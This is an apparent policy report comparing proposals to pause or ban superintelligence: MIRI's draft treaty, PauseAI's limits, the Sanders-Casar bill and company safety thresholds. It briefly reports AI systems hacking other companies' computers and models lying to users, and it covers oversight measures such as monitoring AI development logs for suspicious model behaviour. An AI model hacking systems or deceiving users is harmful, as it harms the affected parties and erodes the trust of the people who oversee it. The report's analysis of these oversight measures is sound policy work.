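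A ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large clusters. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models, so governments might be able to track most of them. But millions of people know the basics, and a handful of them working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to find. Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

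### Who would run it

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. Other countries could join the treaty, but the draft leaves open which of them might negotiate a seat on the Council. The Council could take new measures only by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work and propose changes to the FLOP limits and other definitions, but each Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

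The veto makes the halt hard to weaken, since neither Washington nor Beijing could raise the limits alone, but also hard to tighten. If algorithms improved despite the research ban, the technical body would need to lower the FLOP limit, and either government could block any reduction meant to last more than thirty days.

### How long it lasts and how a country leaves

Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration", a phrase borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The agreement has no end date, so nobody would have to renew it.

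A member can withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those months it must help the other members confirm that it will be unable to train or use dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also either send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, into custody that the Council approves, or permanently disable them.

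A country could leave the treaty, but it could not lawfully keep the means to build what the treaty forbids. The drafters say this goes further than anything they readily found in older treaties. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or limited military strikes to stop anyone, including a country that had withdrawn, from developing superintelligence.

A small country seems more likely to hand over its chips than the United States or China. Article XV does not suspend a departing country's seat on the Council, so either founding member could spend its final year vetoing every proposed destination for its hardware. It could also ignore the requirement to hand it over. The drafters acknowledge that withdrawal is difficult to prevent in practice, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from continuing its nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They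 suggest stronger measures that are not in the draft but that governments could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

Under Article XIV, any fundamental change to the agreement requires an amendment, which takes effect when all members of the Council agree to it. The other countries in the treaty can recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. Three years after the treaty takes effect, and every three years after that, the Council must invite every member to a review conference to check that the treaty is achieving its aims. The conference does not have to decide whether the halt is still necessary, and the limits stay in force whatever its outcome.

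Governments could also loosen the halt without an amendment. The technical body can change the FLOP limits unless a Council member vetoes the change, so it could raise them from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ and later to 10²⁶. In practice, both the United States and China would still have to consent, but they could resume development gradually this way.

### What would have to change before development resumed

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. That sounds like an open-ended pause, but the treaty itself contains no test of safety that would end the restrictions, so in legal terms it is an indefinite halt. In the paper that accompanies the treaty, they suggest several conditions for lifting it:

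- an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a single, globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

Leaders might also want progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and the risk of international conflict. The proposal leaves the details open to debate. None of the conditions would bind the Council, which could keep the halt after scientists had met all of them or lift it before they had met any. It is also unclear whether anyone could reliably judge if such conditions had been met.

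The same paper describes six stages through which governments might adopt the treaty and eventually move beyond it, presenting them as a possible path without recommending it over others. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. In the second, they would set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking compliance, and in the fourth the treaty would come into force.

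In stage five, "Solving for ASI", governments would use the halt to work on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power. In stage six, the world would apply the solutions and build superintelligence safely. The plan covers entering the halt in far more detail than leaving it. Stage six is a single sentence, with no date and no indication of who would decide that stage five was complete.

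### The book's version and the 2026 publications

MIRI's staff had published a similar treaty two months earlier, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, as an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits and 16-chip threshold, unlimited duration, and nearly identical withdrawal terms. Its chip threshold is twice the eight-chip limit that the book calls clearly safe. Scher had also used a limit of eight H100s in his talk that August.

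The main differences are in who decides:

| | Book's draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 seats: 5 for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, 10 elected | The United States and China at first |
| Changes to training limits | Need a majority on the Council to last more than 30 days | Either Council member can veto them |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
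| Amendments | Any treaty member can block them | Need only the Council's consensus |

Under the book's draft, a majority of the Council could have raised the FLOP limits over American or Chinese objections, while even the smallest member could have blocked a formal amendment. The November draft gives the United States and China control of both decisions, which probably makes it easier for those two governments to accept and harder for the others. The book's draft would also have created an International Superintelligence Agency to do most of the inspecting. In the November draft, the two countries run their own verification efforts alongside the technical body and receive all the information it collects.

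The default for medium-sized runs has also changed. In the book's draft, a run could go ahead if the agency was slow to respond, unless the agency asked for more time. In the November draft, a run must wait until inspectors from both countries sign, however long that takes.

The book's supplement also contains no plan for resuming development. Its notes explain that agreeing on a positive vision for AI would be an additional difficult step, and that governments can agree to stop the race without that agreement. The six stages in the November paper partly fill this gap, but they are not part of the treaty's text.

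MIRI does not appear to have revised the terms in 2026. Its May summary gives the same limits, the paper appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on 15 July, and by September MIRI's technical governance team had listed no replacement for the agreement. MIRI also published work on weaknesses in the scheme, including an April post on covert training spread across many sites and an August post on what happens to training limits when models gain more from extra computing at the time of use.

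### Why so long, and why now

The main reason to plan a halt lasting decades is insurance, since Scher and colleagues concede that even a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially. Scher compared this with plans in which American companies race ahead of China and then use their lead to work on safety, which he said leave only a couple of months to solve every problem.

Being able to end the halt early is a sensible argument for not fixing a date in advance, but the Council's rules weaken it because both the United States and China would have to agree. If alignment researchers succeeded after six years, one government might still refuse because it expected the other to benefit more from a restart. Requiring both to agree makes the halt harder to lift too soon, but also risks keeping it in place after it has served its purpose.

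Scher and colleagues also answer people who would rather continue for now and pause later. In his talk, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver should brake because the edge is getting closer and he doesn't know where it is. The comparison leaves out any benefit of driving on, which is what most opponents of a halt care about.

The practical reasons for acting early are stronger. Every year companies install more chips in more places, which makes them harder to track. The drafters thought that states probably had no large secret data centres in 2025, but might build them once they understood what superintelligence could do for them. Monitoring would also get harder as models became more capable. The treaty lets people keep running existing models, which the drafters considered acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring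 superintelligence much closer.

That judgement now looks out of date, because METR found that AI probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues had written that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and that advances in AI could make it less effective. By that reasoning, a government adopting the draft at the end of 2026 would probably have to add rules about what existing models may do, and inspections to check compliance.

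### The costs its authors concede

The drafters admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", and that their plan would put a heavy burden on AI researchers even if it left other fields mostly alone. Some researchers might lose their jobs. Governments would interview them and keep records of where they worked, and could impose severe penalties for banned research.

A government could also abuse these powers, since centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers would all be useful to an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards, and respond that superintelligence would concentrate power much more. If a private company built one and kept control of it, they expect that between one and ten people might be in charge of the world's most powerful technology. Their comparison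 is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but a country that adopted the treaty would face the risk of surveillance even if superintelligence were many decades away.

The economic cost is hard to estimate. Scher compared the halt with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. He put the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion and Nvidia's stock market value at $4 trillion. The ratio means little because market size and company value are different measures, but the AI industry clearly has far more to lose. The treaty would let companies keep selling access to existing models and building specialised ones, but companies and their customers would give up the gains from more capable general-purpose models for as long as the halt lasted.

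The drafters accepted a less secure halt to keep some of these benefits. If governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips intact, it could restart quickly and leave the others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good monitoring and firm enforcement would be enough, but they do not assume the agreement would last. They warn that leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the halt and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

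## Pauses and bans that last until AI is shown to be safe

MIRI's draft treaty has unlimited duration and lets its Council decide when the halt ends. Other campaigners include an end condition in their demand, asking governments to stop AI development until it is safe. If nobody can meet that condition, the stop will last as long as one with no condition. How temporary these proposals are therefore depends on what developers would have to show, and on whether anyone could show it.

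### PauseAI's limits

PauseAI, a campaign group, has published several versions of a proposal for a worldwide treaty. In the one dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4, to last until developers could make such systems safe and democratic institutions could control them. A system would count as stronger if it passed any one of three limits:

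- 10¹² parameters, another word for weights;
- 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute;
- capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's.

An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would decide what developers could train. The treaty would allow a general-purpose system above the limits only if its safety could be guaranteed. Smaller models, perhaps those with as few as 1 billion parameters, would need the agency's approval too. That is tiny by current standards (GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020). The agency would also have to approve releases. The limits would not apply to narrow systems, such as software that helps diagnose cancer from images.

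PauseAI's compute limit is half of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took, so it would have covered GPT-4. The capability limit is now much stricter. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it rose about 60-fold between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and early December 2026. At that rate, a developer could now match GPT-4 with about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 took. That is about a thirtieth of PauseAI's compute limit and below the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft bans training. Unlike a compute limit, a capability limit doesn't need revising as algorithms improve. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, which is a drawback of any capability limit.

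In the version dated 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86%. A fixed score is easier to enforce than a comparison, but exam scores are a poor guide to danger, because a developer could train a model heavily on hacking and leave it mediocre at exams.

PauseAI also changed its plan for getting a treaty. In 2024 it wanted world leaders to agree on one at a summit and every UN member to sign it. By February 2025 three AI safety summits had produced nothing legally binding, and PauseAI wanted a faster process that no single country could veto. It still wanted every country's support, which is hard to reconcile with overriding countries that object. In both versions of the plan, PauseAI urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause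 immediately, but concedes that no country can be expected to keep pausing for long if its competitors don't.

### How temporary the pause would be

PauseAI asks for "a pause" in the 2024 version and "a temporary pause" in the 2025 version, but the conditions for ending it are the same. In both, PauseAI admits that the alignment problem "may be unsolvable" and adds, "In that case, we should never allow training of such systems."

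So the pause could last three years or for ever, depending on a scientific question that nobody can answer yet. If its condition proves impossible to meet, the pause becomes a permanent ban, but nobody would be able to say when that had happened. Researchers would struggle to show that no one will ever solve a problem, so an unsolvable problem would look to them like one that needed a few more years of work.

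The condition is also very demanding. Aviation regulators require manufacturers to keep the risk of a crash below some very low level, not to guarantee that an airliner will never crash. If PauseAI means "guaranteed" literally, its pause could outlast MIRI's halt, which governments could lift once experts broadly agreed that alignment methods worked. Even if developers learned to build controllable AI, PauseAI would allow it only under strong democratic control, because the group considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to run.

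PauseAI's long-term plans suggest that it takes the possibility of a very long stop seriously. It expects that people will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore wants governments to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and holding back advances in chips. These measures resemble the research restrictions in MIRI's draft, and a group that expected a pause of only a few years would have little reason to propose them.

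PauseAI's version differs from an indefinite halt mainly in that it contains a test. A developer that thought it had passed could take its evidence to the agency and ask to train one particular model. To refuse, the agency would have to explain why the evidence fell short. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could refuse to lift the limits without giving a reason. But PauseAI doesn't say what would count as a guarantee, and it warns that testing a finished model's abilities is not enough. Until a developer can plausibly claim to have met the standard, it would notice no difference between the two schemes.

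The word "temporary" matters for winning support. PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans backed a pause. Those respondents did not necessarily agree to a halt that might last beyond their lifetimes, and a government that relied on the polls could lose support after a few years.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio and many others, including Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, signed a shorter demand. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later Senate bill, quotes their call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They said governments should not lift it until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

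The words "not lifted before" set a minimum. If both conditions were met, governments could end the prohibition, but the statement would not require them to. In that respect it is closer to an indefinite halt than PauseAI's proposal is, since someone would still have to decide to lift the prohibition. It also gives the public something like a veto, because the prohibition would stay if most people did not want superintelligence, even if every alignment researcher were satisfied. The statement does not specify how anyone would establish that a consensus existed, which is itself a hard question.

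Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected that the first condition is circular. According to Marketing AI Institute, he asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He argued that governments would therefore need a "sanctioned venue and institution" to build it in, which would give the most powerful technology ever conceived to the same bodies that already control armies and police. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

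The signatories asked for consensus, which is less than proof, and people sometimes agree that a design is safe before anyone builds it. Nuclear regulators, for example, approve reactor designs before construction. But they rely on well-understood physics and decades of experience with similar reactors, and nobody has either for superintelligence. Researchers could collect some evidence from weaker systems, which the statement does not prohibit, but that evidence might not apply to stronger ones.

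Ball's prediction of a government project is also reasonable. MIRI suggests a single, globally monitored project as one condition for lifting its halt. PauseAI insists that no one company or country should control superintelligence, which points in a similar direction. The two sides expect much the same institution but disagree about whether it would be the safest or the most dangerous place to build superintelligence. Their answers depend on whether they are more afraid of losing control of a superintelligence or of a government controlling one.

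### Banning a result or banning an activity

PauseAI and MIRI mainly want to stop an activity. An inspector can find out, at least in principle, whether a company has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The signatories of the 2025 statement wanted governments to prohibit a result, superintelligence. An activity limit would require a company with a larger run in progress to shut it down on the first day. Under a prohibition on superintelligence, every company could say, probably sincerely, that its next model will not be superintelligent, and carry on. In practice, the prohibition would work like a conditional pause that takes effect only when a company gets close to superintelligence, and nobody knows where that point is.

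There are still good reasons to define a prohibition by the result it forbids. Such a prohibition does not become obsolete when algorithms improve, and it does not restrict large models that pose no threat. People who disagree about whether today's AI is dangerous can support it together, which probably helped the statement attract signatures.

Activity limits can also miss their target, as a FLOP limit set between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have done. Legal researchers call this the "governance misspecification problem" in an article listed on the Institute for Law & AI's site. Lawmakers cannot measure what they care about, so they write rules about something they can measure, and the two do not always match. The article examines compute thresholds as one example.

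The main legal objection to defining a ban by its outcome comes from Katalina Hernandez's *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025). Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez, a lawyer, objects that a court could not confirm that a system met this definition until humans were extinct, and by then no court would exist. She wants the law to forbid the dangerous steps that come before such an outcome. European data protection law already lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in, and American export law punishes unlicensed sales of restricted software whatever the seller intended.

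She was partly answering TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like* (2024), which raised the possibility that vague definitions are not a serious obstacle, because laws often work despite them. Hernandez replied that society can absorb an occasional mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. She also expected companies to exploit any vagueness, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law. Fines would not stop them, because a rich enough company can treat a fine as a business expense. The European Union's AI Act illustrates her concern. It bans certain kinds of AI, but a company can still build them internally, and the usual penalty for selling them is a fine.

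Hernandez pointed to nuclear agreements as a better model, citing limits such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The comparison is looser than she suggests, because no treaty bans countries from exceeding these figures. The plutonium and uranium figures are the amounts that international inspectors try to make sure nobody diverts, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. They are still useful as a model in that an inspector can measure them.

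Hernandez's own examples for AI were the abilities to replicate without human help, acquire resources on a large scale, and deceive systematically. These are harder to measure than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Inspectors would have to test a model to find out whether it deceives people systematically, and a model that was good at deception might pass. Computing power is probably AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, but Hernandez dismissed compute caps as blunt tools that company lawyers would find their way around.

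Her objection is decisive against a law that waits for the harm itself, but weaker against one that bans a capability, such as being able to plan the destruction of humanity, because a capability exists before anyone uses it. The difficulty is then finding a test for the capability that is reliable and safe to run. MIRI's draft addresses this by banning superintelligence in its first article and enforcing the ban through controls on chips and FLOP. Any serious prohibition would probably need to combine a capability ban with such controls.

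### The campaign for prohibition in 2026

During 2026 campaigners increasingly asked for a prohibition instead of a pause. The most prominent was Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the nonprofit ControlAI. In *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he had already argued for a worldwide ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. In June he made the diplomatic case for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In September he argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

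A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, set out steps for the same idea. Britain's AI Security Institute studies and tests models, but only when companies agree. The commentary proposed that Britain first prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil, then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. It argued that all governments should in principle be able to agree, because a technology that nobody could control would take away every state's sovereignty.

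If superintelligence would escape everyone's control, this is a strong argument, and it avoids the usual problem with arms control, where each side wants the weapon for itself and hopes the other will give it up. But governments have to believe the premise first. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Donald Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the United States ahead of China. A president who sees superintelligence as a prize will naturally think it is in his interest to build it. Campaigners would have to convince him that no one could control it before they could appeal to his interests.

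A British ban would not bind developers in the United States or China, so most of its value would come from the coalition that followed. Legislators in Britain and the United States had nonetheless taken up the cause by 2026, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cited recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other companies' computers. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright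 ban. He and Casar released the bill on 23 September.

Sanders's proposal would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure PauseAI chose. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

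Sanders had tried another approach in March. In U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), he proposed a moratorium on building new data centres. The three stops have quite different endings:

| Stop | What it covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium (March) | Construction of new data centres | Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI |
| Pause (September) | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | The new department has its staff and its rules |
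| Ban (September) | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Nothing, short of repeal |

Neither of the first two endings requires anyone to show that AI is safe. The September pause would end once the department existed and had written rules, regardless of their quality. An administration that wanted to resume quickly could hire fast and write lenient rules. If Congress refused to fund the department, the pause would continue, so opponents of the pause would have to help build the department to end it.

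After that, the ban on superintelligence would matter more, and its definition has already changed. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary released with the announcement, counted as superintelligence any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That definition might well have covered models already on sale. The bill itself, as Stan describes it, covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is still a lower bar than being substantially smarter than humans at everything, and which systems met it would depend a lot on whether a court compared them with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

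A system would also count as superintelligence if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity, which is close to the definition in MIRI's draft. Hernandez's problem remains, because someone would have to establish, without letting the system try, that it could do this.

The sponsors seem to have seen the difficulty, because the bill also names "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Reports differ on how the bill would treat systems that have them. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for. Existing models sometimes lie to their users, so a strict ban on systems that deceive humans could take much of today's AI off the market,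 whereas a list of warning signs would only help the department decide where to look.

The penalties are more severe than the fines Hernandez worried about. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The ban covers development as well as sale, so a company could not lawfully keep a superintelligence for its own use. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built.

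Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, confirms that the prohibition is meant to be permanent. But a later Congress could repeal it like any other law, without China's agreement or scientists' approval. In that way, it would be easier to undo than MIRI's indefinite halt, which the United States and China would have to agree to lift. Not all the bill's supporters seem to have a permanent ban in mind, either. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

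The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, and some people who worry about superintelligence think it goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledged that others, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

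That objection is harder to answer for the pause than for the ban. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, but the pause would not depend on them. If Chinese developers are about three months behind, as the most recent comparison of general capabilities suggests, they would probably catch up before a new cabinet department had hired its staff and written its first rules. The ban on superintelligence would not put American companies at a disadvantage in that race until one of them was close to building it.

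## Pauses triggered by dangerous capabilities

Under a conditional pause, developers continue their work until someone finds that a model has reached a capability threshold set in advance. AI companies have included such thresholds in their own safety policies since 2023, and in 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed putting one in a treaty. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, would start immediately, regardless of what today's models can do.

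### How an if-then commitment works

Bengio, Hinton and other researchers, who recommended the idea in the journal *Science* in 2024, called it an "if-then commitment". If a model has a certain ability, then its developer must take certain precautions. Writing one takes four steps, illustrated here with the weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

1. Name a capability. Anthropic's is the ability to give significant help to someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and use a chemical or biological weapon.
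2. Test for it. Testers give the model the problems such a person would face and judge whether its answers would get them past the hard parts.
3. Name the safeguards a developer needs at that level. Anthropic uses software that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones, limits on who gets unscreened access, payments to outsiders who find ways round the screening, and protection against theft of the weights.
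4. Stop if the safeguards are missing. The developer may not release the model, or in stricter versions may not keep training, until they are ready.

A dangerous capability triggers a pause only if the safeguards for it are not ready, so developers usually do not have to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a similar threshold. The safeguards were ready, so the company activated them and released the model.

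The pause begins when an AI system has a dangerous capability and the safeguard for it is missing, and it continues by default until the safeguard exists.

Testers also have to give a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and to have them trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below that level. In the worst case, a model could just miss triggering the warning, and its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, the factor of six equals eight or nine months of progress, and the remaining 1.5 about two months. If AI doubled the speed of progress, both periods would halve.

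In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed margin. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that its methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from the threshold. Instead, it required itself to argue, for each model, that it was far enough away. This requirement more honestly reflects what the tests can measure, but it gives outsiders much less to check.

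### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and what it promises now

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described this as a public commitment covering both training and release.

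The promise always included an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if any rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards and so put the world at serious risk.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy, a rewrite that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The company reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. This is a good argument against a long pause by a single company, but it is weaker against a pause of a month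 or two, during which a leading developer would lose some of its lead but keep its place in the field.

The timing looked bad because two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would not necessarily have led to a pause, however. The old policy called for a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and Anthropic published such a report anyway.

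Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which any company can do without a policy.

Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must still delay in some situations, but these depend on its rivals. The duties concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

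| Position of Anthropic's rivals | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
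| One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| One is close behind and careless | No duty to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the other three leave out, not something Anthropic wrote. It describes the situation that people who fear a race worry about most. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models would create much of the risk anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must describe what it did to push for regulation.

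Anthropic's competitors have similarly flexible policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capabilities. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. On paper, this is a firmer promise to stop than any in Anthropic's current policy. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms that the risk has actually changed and publicly discloses the adjustment.

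Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, said that if a model neared a critical level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or deployment on hold or add further protocols. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies therefore kept the option of doing less if a rival did less, so their promises are weakest under close competition.

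### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research because such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of employing them. It also considers the threshold met if capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at double both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI helped much. In this second case, automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

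Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in a year is 9 × 9 = 81 times. This is a much higher threshold than doubling how much each researcher gets done, since twice the research effort may not bring twice the progress. In July, Anthropic also excluded cases where AI only keeps overall progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

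In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

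On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the earlier statement is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The filing did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, so nobody outside the company could check the forecast.

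Meeting the threshold required the company to do a good deal of security and alignment work, but not to stop training. It had to complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It had to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also had to assess its models' alignment systematically, become better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it paid to look for them, and publish the results for outside review.

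Anthropic recommends stricter standards for the whole industry at this threshold. Developers should make a strong argument that neither spies from the most powerful states nor their own chief executives could use their models to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, by accident or on purpose. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting those standards if other developers don't. It has a duty to delay when it is clearly ahead, but it could not easily have invoked that duty because the leading companies are so close. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

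On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the models' alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for catching misuse improved. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

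Amodei called the training delay proactive and said that no security incident had caused it. The delay came less than three weeks after the filing, so the threshold may well have influenced the decision, but the policy did not require a delay. It is best understood as a voluntary pause that has a minimum length and ends when the company is satisfied with its own work.

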